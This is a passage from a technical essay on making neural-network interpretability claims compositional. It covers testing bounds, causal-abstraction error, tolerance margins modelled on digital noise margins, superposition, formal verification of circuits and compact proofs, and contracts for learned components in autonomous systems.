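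The limit holds only for inputs from the same distribution as the test inputs, in this case random formulas with ten clauses, half of them satisfiable. It does not cover formulas that someone writes to make the model fail. The analyst must also keep the test inputs separate from those used to choose the maps and the program, since otherwise a perfect score may only reflect how they were fitted to those inputs.

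Even when test inputs come from the right distribution, a small failure rate can leave many failures. If the ten-digit chain passes 80,000 random tests, it could still be wrong on up to about 374,000 of its ten billion inputs, at 95% confidence. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million tests without a failure, and showing that it is below one in a billion takes about three billion. Only testing every input can show that the rate is zero. This is feasible for addition modulo 113, which has only 12,769 possible inputs.

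Testing components separately gives a looser statistical limit on the whole program's error than testing the program directly. Suppose each of 12 components passes the same 80,000 tests. Each 95% limit has a 5% chance of being wrong, so we can guarantee only 40% confidence that all 12 hold. To get 95% confidence in all 12, each limit has to rise to about 0.000069, and adding them up gives 0.00082 for the whole chain. But if we run the program from the start on the same 80,000 inputs, compare only the final result, and find no mismatches, the limit is 0.0000374, which is 22 times smaller. For a network that nobody will change, direct prefix tests are therefore simpler and stronger. Component tests still help locate a fault and decide which measurements to repeat after a replacement.

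### Errors between models and errors along a chain

Theorists have also studied how approximation errors combine, and one of their results looks as if it might extend the composition theorem to imperfect components. Rischel and Weichwald (2021), in *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models*, consider a detailed model M, a simpler model M′ and an even simpler model M″. They prove that

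error from M to M″ ≤ error from M to M′ + error from M′ to M″.

Their models are probabilistic, so the error compares distributions of outcomes. For each intervention in the simpler model, one carries out a corresponding intervention in the detailed model, translates the outcome into the simpler model's terms, and measures the Jensen–Shannon distance between its distribution and the one the simpler model predicts. If a fair coin toss decides which of the two distributions to draw an outcome from, the distance is the square root of the average number of bits the outcome provides about the toss. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no outcomes in common. The error of the simpler model is the largest distance over all interventions.

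The inequality holds because this distance obeys the triangle inequality and because processing two sets of outcomes in the same way never makes them easier to tell apart. Other common measures do not have both properties. Rischel and Weichwald simplify a model of a room with two air conditioners by removing the influence of one and then the other. Under Kullback–Leibler divergence, another standard way to compare distributions, the two simplifications have errors of 0.22 and 0.39 for one setting of the air conditioners, but the total error is 1.52, more than their sum of 0.61. The original model predicts a temperature above the lowest value in 39% of cases, and the final model does so in 0.01%. Under Rischel and Weichwald's own measure, the errors are 0.20 and 0.22, and the total is 0.37, below their sum of 0.42.

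This is the approximate version of the stacking theorem, and it has the same limitation. For the addition network, it starts from the error of the whole two-step program and doesn't derive that error from A and B.

The measure is also of little use for deterministic networks. Once an intervention fixes all the inputs, the network and the program each produce a single outcome, so the distance between them is either 0 or 1. Because the error is the largest distance over all interventions, one wrong answer among ten billion raises it to 1. Small error figures for such a network have to come from averaging over inputs.

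Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas (2023), in *Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning*, prove the same inequality for stacked models and show that no similar inequality holds along a chain within one model. In their counterexample, the simpler model has the arrows X → Y → Z, and the detailed model also has a direct arrow from X to Z. The error can be zero from X to Y and from Y to Z but nonzero from X to Z.

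A version with coins shows how this happens. In the detailed model, X is a fair coin toss, Y copies X, and Z is 1 if X and Y differ. In the simpler model, Y also copies X, but Z is a separate fair coin toss. Fixing X has the same effect on Y in both models. Fixing Y in the detailed model leaves X random, so Z is 1 half the time, as in the simpler model. But fixing X in the detailed model makes Z always 0, because Y copies X, while in the simpler model Z is still 1 half the time.

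The composition theorem excludes this case because the component that computes Z reads X, which the simpler program doesn't declare as an input. Intervening only on Y didn't reveal this direct connection because the results were averaged over X.

Palumbo and colleagues' bound holds despite the direct connection because it compares the network and program on each input instead of comparing distributions. In ordinary runs Z is always 0, so a program step that predicts Z from Y without error must return 0, which makes the whole program correct too. But the bound covers only ordinary runs. If an experimenter sets Y to the opposite of X, the network returns 1 and the program still returns 0.

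Zennaro and colleagues give a second counterexample, in which two interventions have zero error separately but not together. A variable outside the simpler model adds noise that remains when only one of the two intervened variables is fixed and disappears when both are fixed. Without a rule for combining errors, an analyst may have to check the effect of every set of program variables on every other set. Zennaro and colleagues estimate that this takes about 2^(2n) checks for n variables, or nearly 17 million for a chain of 12. Checking each variable only against its parents takes 12 checks. With contracts, those 12 checks are enough, but only if every component satisfies its guarantee exactly and has no undeclared inputs.

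### Claiming the program for fewer inputs

Another response to an imperfect score is to apply each program only to the inputs on which it fits. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, propose describing a network with several simple programs used this way. On versions of GPT-2 small that they fine-tuned on two toy tasks, these combinations were more accurate than single programs. They also found that IIA tended to fall as the programs were used to explain more inputs.

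For the addition network that fails only when x and y are both 9, the analyst can exclude those inputs. The program then covers 99% of inputs, and IIA is 100% for all swaps among them. More importantly, A now satisfies an exact contract with a narrower assumption, so the composition theorem applies again, which it did not when the score was 99% over all inputs.

The restriction has to be a rule that someone can apply before running the network, such as "not both nines". If the analyst instead defines the set as all inputs that passed the test, nobody can tell whether a new input belongs to the set without testing it. A rule found by looking at failures also needs fresh test data, because it may fit only the failures in the first sample.

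Exclusions can accumulate along a chain just as errors do. If each of 12 components excludes a different 5% of the inputs, the program covers only 40% of them, the same figure as the worst-case bound. The bound doesn't identify which inputs make up the 40%, but explicit exclusions let a user check whether a particular input is covered and, if it isn't, send it to a different system.

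## Tolerance margins that keep small errors from accumulating

A trained component rarely writes the same activation every time it computes a given program value. Suppose A in the addition network should write h = S, which is 9 on the input (4,5,6), but writes 9.04. If the contract allows only the 19 whole numbers, A violates it, even though 9.04 clearly encodes 9. The contract can instead give each value a tolerance region, the set of activations that count as encoding it.

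Suppose A guarantees that the activation h it writes is within 0.1 of S, and B guarantees to return exactly s + z whenever h is within 0.3 of a whole number s from 0 to 18. Every activation A may write then satisfies B's assumption, so the composition theorem applies unchanged and the network returns exactly x + y + z on all 1,000 inputs, even if h never equals S exactly. The abstraction map rounds h to the nearest whole number and is undefined on activations outside every region, such as 9.4.

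The remaining 0.2 is a margin. Someone can round A's weights or retrain A without checking B again, as long as A's output stays within 0.3 of the sum.

Tolerance regions allow more than one activation per value, but they still prevent the map from doing the addition if each region is a small ball around a single code. When A only copies x and y into two neurons, (0, 9) and (9, 0) both represent the sum 9. Any ball that contains both points also contains (4, 4), which represents 8, or (5, 5), which represents 10.

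### Why distance bounds are not enough

One could instead limit how much each component magnifies an error. A function has Lipschitz constant K if K is the smallest number such that its outputs are never more than K times as far apart as its inputs. If every step in a chain has Lipschitz constant K and adds an error of up to 0.01 of its own, a chain that starts without error has an error after n steps of at most

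0.01 × (1 + K + K² + … + Kⁿ⁻¹).

After ten steps, the bound is 10.23 for K = 2, 0.1 for K = 1, and just under 0.02 for K = 0.5. A bound of 10.23 is useless if neighbouring program values are 1 apart.

Requiring K = 0.5 everywhere doesn't solve the problem, because each component then also halves the distance between the codes for 8 and 9. After ten steps the codes are at most 0.001 apart, which is much less than the possible error. A component has to shrink differences within a tolerance region while keeping the regions apart. For the addition network, this function does both:

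R(h) = the sum over s = 0, 1, …, 17 of [ReLU(h − s − 0.3) − ReLU(h − s − 0.7)] / 0.4,

where ReLU(t) is t if t is positive and 0 otherwise. Its graph is a staircase. If h is within 0.3 of a whole number from 0 to 18, R returns that number exactly, and between the flat steps it climbs with a slope of 2.5. A layer of 36 neurons can compute R, so B can use it to clean up h before adding z.

The Lipschitz constant of R is 2.5, the slope of its steepest part. For ten such components in a row, each adding an error of up to 0.01, the distance bound is about 64. The actual error never exceeds 0.01, because every component receives an activation on a flat step and removes the incoming error. The distance bound is loose because it uses the steepest slope everywhere, even where the contract guarantees that the function is flat.

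Only some components have to remove errors. With K = 2, an error of 0.01 grows to 0.03, 0.07 and 0.15 over three ordinary steps, and a fourth would take it to 0.31. A chain that accepts errors up to 0.3 therefore needs one restoring component after every three ordinary ones. Distance bounds help determine how far apart the restoring components can be.

### The static discipline

Electronic engineers solved the same problem for voltages. MIT OpenCourseWare's undergraduate lecture notes *The Digital Abstraction* (2017) start with an analogue system that represents the brightness of each point in an image as a voltage between 0 and 1. The system passes the image through blocks that copy it and an even number of blocks that invert it, so the output should match the input. In practice the output is blurred, because each block adds a small error and the errors accumulate. No block can correct them,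 because a slightly wrong voltage is also a valid voltage for a slightly different image.

The remedy is to use voltages to represent only 0 and 1. A single threshold between the two would be hard to apply to voltages close to it, so the notes introduce a forbidden zone in which a device may do anything. They also set stricter limits for outputs than for inputs. In their example, an inverter (which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0) must read any input of 1 volt or less as 0 and any input of 3 volts or more as 1. It must output at most 0.5 volts for a 0 and at least 3.5 volts for a 1. The half-volt gaps between the input and output limits are called noise margins.

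The static discipline requires a device to produce valid outputs whenever its inputs are valid. It also requires a table of the device's outputs and a limit on its delay. The notes show that any circuit of such devices also obeys the discipline if it has no loops and each input connects to a single source. The argument takes the devices in order, as the composition proof does.

The notes also explain why linear parts can't do this. The inverter's output has to fall from at least 3.5 volts to at most 0.5 as its input rises from 1 to 3. That is a drop of at least 3 volts over a range of 2, so the slope must be steeper than 1 somewhere. But it can't be that steep everywhere, because the output has to stay within the same range as the input. The staircase R has both steep and shallow parts for the same reason.

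A circuit designer chooses the thresholds and builds every part to meet them, whereas an analyst has to find out whether a trained network has any. The margin in a network has to allow for variation such as differences between inputs that share a program value, changes to the weights, and traces of other variables stored in the same neurons, but not for thermal noise, because activations contain none.

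### Reading at 0.5 and writing at 2

The last component of the 2-SAT model applies "or" to 34 neurons. Palumbo and colleagues decode an activation above 0.5 as true, but when they insert values, they write 2 for true and 0 for false. Without this amplification, replacing the first two components with program steps changes more answers: 24.9% instead of about 1.3% with the decision trees, and 13.5% instead of 0.3% with the simpler rules.

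Palumbo and colleagues report that the amplification is necessary but do not discuss it in terms of margins. One interpretation is that the last component treats a narrower range of activations as true than the map does. Each of the 34 neurons adds more than 2.9 times its activation to the score for "satisfiable", while the layer's attention heads lower that score by a nearly constant amount. A single neuron with an activation of 2 adds at least 5.8, which appears to be enough to offset the heads' effect. A neuron just above 0.5 may add only about 1.5, which may not be enough. In contract terms, an activation of 0.6 decodes to true but lies in a forbidden zone for the component that reads it.

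This rarely matters in ordinary runs, where the last component's error is at most 0.43%. Activations just above the threshold must be rare there, or seldom decide the answer alone. The problem appears when the inserted activations come from something other than the original component, as they would after a replacement.

The region for false has a similar problem. If all 34 neurons are at 0.4, each decodes to false, but together they add more than 39 to the score, far more than one true neuron needs to add. To keep the total below 5.8, each would have to stay below about 0.06. The contract could instead limit the sum of the activations, since the list of 34 values is a single program variable. Palumbo and colleagues tested 2 as an arbitrary high value and did not look for the lowest that works, so the width of either region is unknown.

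### Continuous values

The network that adds two numbers modulo 113 seems to have no separate values that tolerance regions could surround. Its program represents a and b by sines and cosines at five frequencies, combines them into the sines and cosines of the sum, and picks the answer that fits best. The ten sines and cosines of the sum never all matched after rounding to one decimal place.

Rounding each number separately is a poor way to define a tolerance region. The rounding intervals touch, so 0.249 and 0.251 count as different values, and all ten numbers have to match at once. The program's ten numbers are real-valued, but they depend only on the sum modulo 113, so they can form only 113 points in ten-dimensional space. For the five frequencies in this network, the two closest points are about 2.2 apart, so the correct point is still the nearest even if all ten numbers are off by 0.3.

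A contract could therefore require the second component to land within, for example, 0.5 of the correct point, and the third to work with any point within 1 of it. This would be much more lenient than rounding to one decimal place, but it would still test what the network stores, unlike a comparison based only on later effects. It is unknown whether the trained network would pass, because Palumbo and colleagues report how often values match, not how far apart they are.

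Some variables are continuous, such as a temperature or a probability. If the input can vary continuously and the component is a continuous function, separate tolerance regions can't cover every input. Suppose a component should write 0 when a sensor reads below 20 degrees and 1 otherwise. As the reading rises from 19 to 21, the activation has to pass through every value between 0 and 1, including values outside both tolerance regions. The contract can exclude readings close to 20, or it can require only that the activation be within some distance of the correct value. In the second case, errors can accumulate again, and one has to bound them with Lipschitz constants.

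### Features in superposition

Language models probably store many more variables than they have neurons. Researchers call this superposition and usually describe it in terms of features, which are properties of the input that the model represents as directions in activation space. If there are more features than dimensions, the directions can't all be at right angles, so reading one feature also picks up some of the others, and this interference uses up the tolerance margin.

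Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, give a lower limit on the interference. If a linear readout of F features from d dimensions returns each feature with its correct strength, the average squared interference between two features is at least

(F − d) / (d(F − 1)).

Therefore, when F is greater than d, the feature strengths can't all be read exactly. A threshold can still recover exactly which features are on, as long as few enough are on at once.

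The margin shrinks as more features are active at once. Suppose three features, each either 0 or 1, lie in a plane with directions 120° apart, and we read each one by projecting the activation onto its direction. Each other active feature then lowers the reading by 0.5. If at most one feature is active, the reading is 1 when the chosen feature is on and at most 0 when it is off, so a threshold of 0.5 leaves a margin of 0.5 on each side. If two may be active, the reading for "on" can fall to 0.5, and the best margin is 0.25. If all three are active, their directions cancel out and the activation is the same as when none is. A contract for this interface therefore has to limit how many features are active at once as well as the error in each one.

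Borobia and colleagues also examined 40 released matrices of feature directions, mostly from sparse autoencoders. For each, they calculated how many features can be active before some feature becomes impossible to recover with any linear rule and threshold. All 40 matrices reached that point with 4 to 40 fewer active features than the same number of random directions in the same dimension. The calculation assumes the worst combination of feature strengths, so it doesn't show that models often misread their features, but a contract has to cover that case. It is also unclear how closely an autoencoder's directions match the features the model itself uses.

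#### Computing with interference

*The Ball and the Box*, by Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), calculates how many dimensions a layer needs to compute with such features. In its main example, m features have random directions in d dimensions, k of them are active, and the layer has to detect, for every pair, whether both features are on. Adding the pair's two readings gives about 0, 1 or 2, so a threshold of 1.5 leaves a margin of 0.5. The interference in each reading is around √(k/d). With 20 active features and 2,000 dimensions, this is 0.1, which seems safe for a single pair. But 10,000 features form about 50 million pairs, and the largest interference among them is much greater than 0.1.

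When k is small enough that log k is negligible beside log m, Li and colleagues find that about 8k log m dimensions are enough for every pair to be correct with probability approaching 1. Moving the threshold close to 2 raises the margin for pairs with one active feature from 0.5 to nearly 1, which reduces the requirement to 2k log m dimensions. These pairs need more of the margin because they far outnumber pairs with two active features, so the largest interference occurs among them.

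Both figures double if the expected number of wrong pairs must approach zero instead. Each feature belongs to many pairs, so an unusually bad reading, though rare, can produce many errors at once and raise the average. Both criteria concern random directions and random sets of active features, so even the stricter one lets some sets fail, which a contract does not allow.

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) considers computation over many layers. It defines a feature as ε-linearly represented if some linear readout is within a tolerance ε of the correct value, 0 or 1, on every input. Linear separability is a weaker condition that only requires a boundary between "on" and "off", and the gap between them can be arbitrarily small. Another layer can compute "both" and "either" from two ε-linearly represented features, but if the features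 are only separable, the combined feature may not be separable even after another layer. A probe that classifies every example correctly therefore doesn't show that the next component has enough margin to use the value.

Hänni and colleagues warn that stacking layers that compute with superposed features can make the error grow exponentially. They solve this by inserting an error-correction layer after each computing layer. The added layer takes on-or-off features with small interference and outputs the same features with that interference reduced by a large factor. This lets a network run a many-step program with many more variables than the network's width. The proof covers sufficiently large networks whose features are on or off, with few active at once. It allows failures on a negligible fraction of inputs, so it supports an exact contract only if someone can identify and exclude those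 inputs.

#### Signs of error correction in language models

Trained models may do something similar. Earlier studies found that small changes to a language model's activations often have almost no effect on later layers. Researchers call the regions where this happens activation plateaus. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether these plateaus are related to features. They reasoned that a model that corrects interference should respond more to a change along one feature than to an equally large change along a mixture of two.

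They constructed candidate features from the difference in activations between matched sentences, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". They then rotated an early activation towards one candidate, or towards a mixture of two, until a late layer changed by more than a set amount. An exponent p summarises the results. If p is 2, mixtures and single features need equally large rotations, after adjusting for the model's sensitivity to each feature. A larger p means that mixtures need a larger rotation. The median p was 2.3 for these candidates and about 2 for random directions, and the difference appeared in all six models they tested.

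At p = 2.3, an even mixture has to be only about 5% larger than a single feature to have the same effect, compared with 41% if the thresholds were fully independent. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim argue that their candidate directions match the true features imperfectly, which would make p too low. In a toy model with known features, p was between 3 and 3.4 and fell towards 2 as they rotated the directions away from the features. They also accept that the plateaus may have another cause, such as a general tendency to pull unusual activations back towards the normal range.

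If the later layers do correct errors, they may already accept a wider region than the earlier layers use, as a contract with margins requires. But each response curve is a median over 30 short text samples, and it measures how much a late layer changes, not whether that layer still holds the right program value. To use a plateau as a tolerance region, someone would have to prove that the later components return the right value at every point in it.

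## Proving a contract for every admissible activation

A tolerance region contains infinitely many activations, so no number of test runs can show that a component handles all of them correctly. Neural network verification is the attempt to prove such statements from the weights.

### What a verifier does

In the formulation used in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026), a verifier takes a network, a condition on its input and a description of forbidden outputs. It then tries to determine whether any input that meets the condition leads to a forbidden output. If it finds such an input, that input is a counterexample. If it proves that none exists, the property holds for every input that meets the condition, including those nobody has tested. The verifier may also return "unknown" because it runs out of time or calculates bounds that are too loose to decide either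 way.

The version of B that cleans up h with the staircase R and then adds z should return 12 whenever h is within 0.3 of 9 and z is 3. The input condition is therefore 8.7 ≤ h ≤ 9.3 with z = 3, and every output except 12 is forbidden.

R consists of 36 ReLU neurons, each of which is either on or off. As long as none of them switches, the whole component is a linear function plus a constant. Between 8.7 and 9.3 none does, since 18 neurons stay on and 18 stay off. The 18 that are on form nine pairs, and each pair contributes

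[(h − s − 0.3) − (h − s − 0.7)] / 0.4 = 1.

So h cancels out, R(h) is 9 throughout, and B returns 12 for every activation in the region.

If the contract allowed h to be within 0.4 of 9, two neurons could switch inside the region, at 8.7 and 9.3. The verifier can split the region into three pieces at those points and check each one. In the lowest piece it finds h = 8.6, for which R returns 8.75 and B returns 11.75. Exact verifiers rely on this kind of splitting, and the number of cases can double with each neuron that may switch.

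Verifiers also calculate bounds to avoid some of the splitting. The crudest method finds a range for each neuron and combines the ranges as if they were independent. On the interval from 8.7 to 9.3, each pair could then contribute anything from −0.5 to 2.5, so R could be anywhere between −4.5 and 22.5. This bound is valid but useless, since R is always 9. A better method expresses each neuron's bounds as linear functions of the input, so that h cancels out. Hadad and colleagues use α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier that combines linear bounds with splitting.

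### One query for each combination of values

A component contract becomes a list of queries, one for each combination of values that the parents can take in the program. For the values v1, …, vk, the query has two parts:

- Input condition: each parent's activation lies in the tolerance region for its value.
- Forbidden output: any activation outside the tolerance region for f(v1, …, vk).

If the verifier proves that no query has a counterexample, the guarantee holds for every admissible activation. As before, the output regions in A's queries must lie inside the input regions in B's queries.

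The addition network still needs 100 queries for A and 190 for B, against 1,000 input cases for the whole network, but each query now covers a whole region instead of a single code. For a chain that adds n digits, the whole has 10ⁿ input cases and the components together need

5(n − 1)(9n + 2)

queries. With six digits there are 1,000,000 input cases and 1,400 queries, made up of 100, 190, 280, 370 and 460 for the five components.

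But a query takes longer than an ordinary run. If each of the 1,400 queries took 45 seconds, a time limit that Hadad and colleagues often use, they would take 17.5 hours, whereas a million runs of a small network take very little time. Contracts have a clearer advantage with twelve digits, which give a trillion inputs but only 6,050 queries, or with continuous inputs, which nobody can enumerate. They lose this advantage when program variables take many values. A step that combines two words from a vocabulary of 50,000 would need 2.5 billion queries, unless a query can encode the program step itself and cover many combinations at once.

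The queries also have to account for bypass paths. If B reads x and y as well as h and z, each query must let x and y take all their permitted values independently of h. Letting x and y be any real numbers from 0 to 9 keeps the count at 190, but B then has to work for values such as x = 4.7, which the contract doesn't require. Checking each pair of digits separately raises the count to 19,000. Proving that the relevant weights are zero would make both approaches unnecessary, but in a transformer the queries usually have to cover a region of the whole residual stream.

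### Circuits with proven agreement

Hadad and colleagues use verifiers for circuit discovery. Researchers usually judge a circuit by replacing everything outside it with fixed activations and comparing its output with the full network's on sample inputs. Hadad and colleagues require the two outputs to agree over continuous regions, and define two versions of this requirement.

A circuit is input-robust if its output stays within δ of the network's for every input within ε of certain examples, while all components outside the circuit hold fixed values such as zero. For images, this means that every pixel may change by up to ε. In symbols, with f_C for the circuit, f_G for the network and α for the fixed values,

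‖f_C(z | rest = α) − f_G(z)‖ ≤ δ for every z in the region.

Suppose a circuit runs on an example x while the components outside it take the activations the full network would give them on another input z in the region. The circuit is patching-robust if its output stays within δ of f_G(x) for every such z.

Verifiers accept one network at a time, but both definitions compare two, so Hadad and colleagues join the network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network, called a siamese encoding. For input robustness, the two halves share an input, and the verifier checks whether their outputs can differ by more than δ. For patching robustness, the halves have separate inputs, and extra connections copy the activations outside the circuit from the full network into the circuit's half.

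#### How sampled circuits fared

The search starts with the full network and goes through its components from the last layers to the first. It removes a component if the verifier can prove that what remains still agrees with the full network. The comparison method follows the same procedure but checks agreement only on the examples themselves, which in most experiments are three images from one class.

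Hadad and colleagues tried both methods on four small vision networks, one each for recognising handwritten digits (MNIST), traffic signs (GTSRB) and everyday objects (CIFAR-10), and one that helps to steer a taxiing aircraft (TaxiNet). The components are neurons in the MNIST network and image filters in the others. The table gives the results for input robustness, with average sizes and times.

| Network | Components | Size of sampled circuit | Sampled circuits that are robust | Size of proven circuit | Time for proven circuit |
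|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 31 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| GTSRB | 48 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 | 72 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| TaxiNet | 8 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

All of the proven circuits are robust by construction, because the method never removes a component without a proof. Most of the sampled circuits matched the network on their examples but stopped matching it under some input change of at most 0.015 per pixel. The proven circuits avoided this with only one to three more components on average, although finding them took minutes instead of a fraction of a second.

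The number of extra neurons a proven circuit needs depends on the size of the region. On MNIST, raising ε from 0.01 to 0.05 left none of the sampled circuits robust, and the proven circuits grew to nearly the whole network, averaging 28.8 of its 31 neurons.

Between 33% and 63% of circuits found by setting outside components to zero or to their averages passed the check for patching robustness. The proven circuits were about the same size, and smaller on MNIST, with 17 neurons instead of 19 or 20. Each took between 3 and 90 minutes to produce.

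These percentages exclude cases in which the final check timed out. At most 5% of cases timed out for input robustness, but 31% did for patching on CIFAR-10. The 46.4% reported for zero patching on the CIFAR-10 network could therefore be anywhere from 32% to 63% of all cases.

#### When is a circuit as small as possible?

Removing components one at a time can stop too early when some of them are redundant. Hadad and colleagues give the example of a network that outputs x2 because its other parts cancel out. Consider a circuit with three parts that compute x2, x1 and x1, and whose outputs are combined by exclusive or. Removing any one part breaks the circuit, but both copies of x1 can be removed together because they cancel each other.

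They prove that the one-at-a-time search avoids this trap if adding components never makes a faithful circuit unfaithful. This property holds when the circuit must be both input-robust and patching-robust, the patching region contains the input region, and the activations in the patching region are "closed under concatenation", meaning that combining some components' activations from one input with other components' activations from another always gives a permitted state. The composition theorem also requires admissible activations to be closed in this way.

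#### Closeness of outputs and program values

Hadad and colleagues prove that a circuit agrees with the network it came from, but this agreement does not establish what program either one computes. In the addition network with compensating offsets, a circuit that contains both A and B matches the network exactly, even with δ = 0, although both components violate the agreed contract.

It doesn't always preserve the network's answer either. On MNIST, δ is 2 and applies to the score of the correct class, so another class could overtake it. In a separate test, Hadad and colleagues required the winning class to keep at least half of its original lead over the runner-up, and 73% of the sampled circuits passed.

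Patching robustness is more useful for contracts, because it limits how much the rest of the network can affect the result. It is still weaker than B's contract requires, because it covers only outside activations that all come from one input close to the examples, whereas a contract must hold for any combination of admissible activations. The siamese encoding would still work for a contract. One half would hold the component and the other the program step, and the forbidden outputs would be those that decode to a different value from the program step's.

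### Comparing a circuit with a program

*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) compares circuits with programs. One task is to close a quotation with the same kind of mark, single or double, that opened it. The program specifies the correct mark, and a solver searches a stated set of prompts for one on which the circuit ranks the other mark higher. If there is none, the circuit and program are equivalent on that set, at least for the choice between those two marks.

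With a finite set of prompts one could simply run them all, as Somani acknowledges. The solver adds claims about continuous changes to activations. Suppose the correct mark y leads its competitor t by a margin m, and u_y and u_t are the weight vectors that turn the final activation into their scores. Changing every coordinate of the activation by up to ε can reduce the margin by at most ε‖u_y − u_t‖₁, where ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute values of the coordinates. The decision is therefore safe exactly when

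m > ε‖u_y − u_t‖₁.

In a model the size of GPT-2 small, a circuit with three connections passed on all 1,280 prompts with ε = 0.01. The smallest margin would have allowed an ε of about 0.015. Checking this along with equivalence and two other properties took 67 seconds.

The result proves that the last step meets its contract throughout a small box around each of 1,280 activations, including at points that no prompt produces. It does not establish contracts for the earlier steps, because the comparison with the program uses only the final choice.

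The verified network also differs from the trained model. After attempts to verify circuits found by the usual methods had failed, Somani removed the model's normalisation layers, replaced attention heads with short programs and adjusted how their output enters the network. On a closely related task with brackets, the extracted circuit matched exactly only when it kept all 144 attention heads. When a program was installed in a smaller model, retraining restored the right answers by bypassing the program. For the larger model, Somani froze all other weights so that training could not create a new bypass. Ruling out a bypass that the model already had requires a separate measurement.

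A verifier can fail to decide, as happened with an earlier small model. The model used a normalisation step made of linear pieces, and for 64 of the 128 inputs in each task, even a change of 0.001 could cross from one piece to another. The verifier's proof covered only one piece, so it returned "unknown", although nobody found a wrong answer. A version of the model without normalisation passed for every size of change tested, up to 0.01.

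Somani's proofs also assume exact arithmetic, while computers run networks with rounded numbers. Running all the prompts in ordinary software checks the translation at those points but not elsewhere in the boxes.

### Compact proofs

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, use an understanding of a network's parts to shorten a proof about its overall accuracy. They trained 151 small transformers, each with one layer and one attention head, to return the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. The head gives about 3.4 times as much weight to a number as to the next smaller one and copies whatever it attends to, so the model usually returns the largest number.

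There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. The networks' average accuracy across all inputs is 99.92%, and computing this takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations per network.

A shorter proof uses the way attention mixes its inputs. Roughly, a mixture of several smaller numbers can't cause a larger error in the head's output than the worst of those numbers could alone. Gross and colleagues prove that if a network answers correctly on certain inputs with at most three distinct numbers, it also answers correctly on related inputs with four, so the number of cases grows with the cube of the vocabulary size instead of its fourth power. This proof takes about 2²⁵ operations, four million times fewer, and guarantees an average accuracy of 95.3%.

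Proofs that also avoid the cubic number of cases take about 2²¹ operations. They group all numbers well below the maximum and use the worst case for that group. The best of the basic versions guarantees 70.2% accuracy. Shorter proofs leave more inputs unproven, even though the network answers nearly all of them correctly.

#### Errors that add up on paper

Gross and colleagues describe their proofs as a pessimal ablation. Wherever the explanation doesn't cover part of the network, they assume that this part does whatever would hurt performance most. The resulting lower bound on performance is valid but can be far below the network's actual performance.

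For any y between 0 and 9, the sum of y and −y is 0. If the two terms are bounded separately, the first is at least 0 and the second at least −9, so the lower bound on the sum is −9. This bound is loose because it allows y to take different values in the two terms. Gross and colleagues reduce this looseness by moving the average effect of a shared variable from one term into the other before bounding them. Without this step, the guarantee falls from 70.2% to 34.9% for about the same number of operations.

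Sometimes no such repair is available. The matrix that determines where the head attends is a product of four matrices, and one simple pattern in it is about 620 times stronger than the next. Approximating the whole product by that pattern causes little error. But approximating each of the four matrices separately, and assuming that their errors combine in the worst way, gives an error bound orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which makes the accuracy guarantee trivial. Gross and colleagues call this the problem of compounding structureless errors. They suspect that many networks have no short explanation for why small errors don't build up.

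Contracts with tolerance regions avoid this problem if some components provably remove errors, because the proof can then start afresh at each such interface.

A compact proof bounds how often the network is wrong, averaged over inputs, without requiring any activation to hold a particular program value. The proof can still hold when the explanation is imperfect, whereas a contract fails if even one admissible activation gives the wrong value.

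#### Later work

Researchers can also use compact proofs to compare explanations, because a better explanation should allow a tighter bound for the same effort. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) applies compact proofs to networks for which researchers had proposed conflicting explanations, and reports that its own explanation gives shorter proofs of tighter bounds. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) gives a formal proof for the layer of ReLU neurons in modular-addition networks, a part that earlier explanations had not covered.

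In both cases people wrote the proofs by hand, which *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) identifies as the main obstacle to extending them to larger models. It proposes deriving proofs from crosscoders, which learn features shared by several layers. According to *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (August 2026), compact proofs and Hadad and colleagues' circuit proofs still work only on small models.

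*BlockCert* (2025) extracts transformer blocks one at a time and attaches a certificate to each. A simple program can check the certificate, so users don't have to trust whoever produced it. The idea comes from proof-carrying code, in which software is distributed with a proof that it obeys a safety policy. A component could be distributed with its contract in the same way. However, the extraction starts from activations recorded on a set of prompts, which are all reachable, so covering the other admissible activations would take further proof.

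### Learned components in larger systems

Engineers had combined contracts with neural networks before this, mostly by treating the whole network as one component of a larger system. In *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018), Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu split the requirement that a car stop within three seconds when a traffic light is red into two contracts. The network must report a red light whenever the camera image shows one, and the brakes and the vehicle must bring the speed to zero in time whenever the network reports one.

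A standard model checker can handle the contract for the brakes. The network's contract is harder to write because nobody has a formal definition of an image that shows a red light. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore group labelled examples into clusters and use a verifier to prove that the network gives the same label to every input within a certain distance of a cluster's centre. The network's contract consists of the regions where this proof succeeds. It guarantees nothing about inputs outside those regions, so the car needs a monitor that detects them and switches to a safe mode.

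A test of the method used a network from ACAS Xu, a system that tells drones how to turn to avoid other aircraft. The verifier proved 125 regions completely safe and another 52 safe against particular wrong advice.

In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) instead analyse the rest of the system without the network and calculate the weakest assumption about the network's outputs that keeps the system safe. An analyst could choose a contract inside a network in the same way, by calculating the widest set of activations on which B works and then requiring A to stay within it. For the B that uses the staircase, that set is every activation within 0.3 of a whole number from 0 to 18, and every activation beyond the two ends of the staircase, where R stays at 0 or 18.

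#### An interface inside the network

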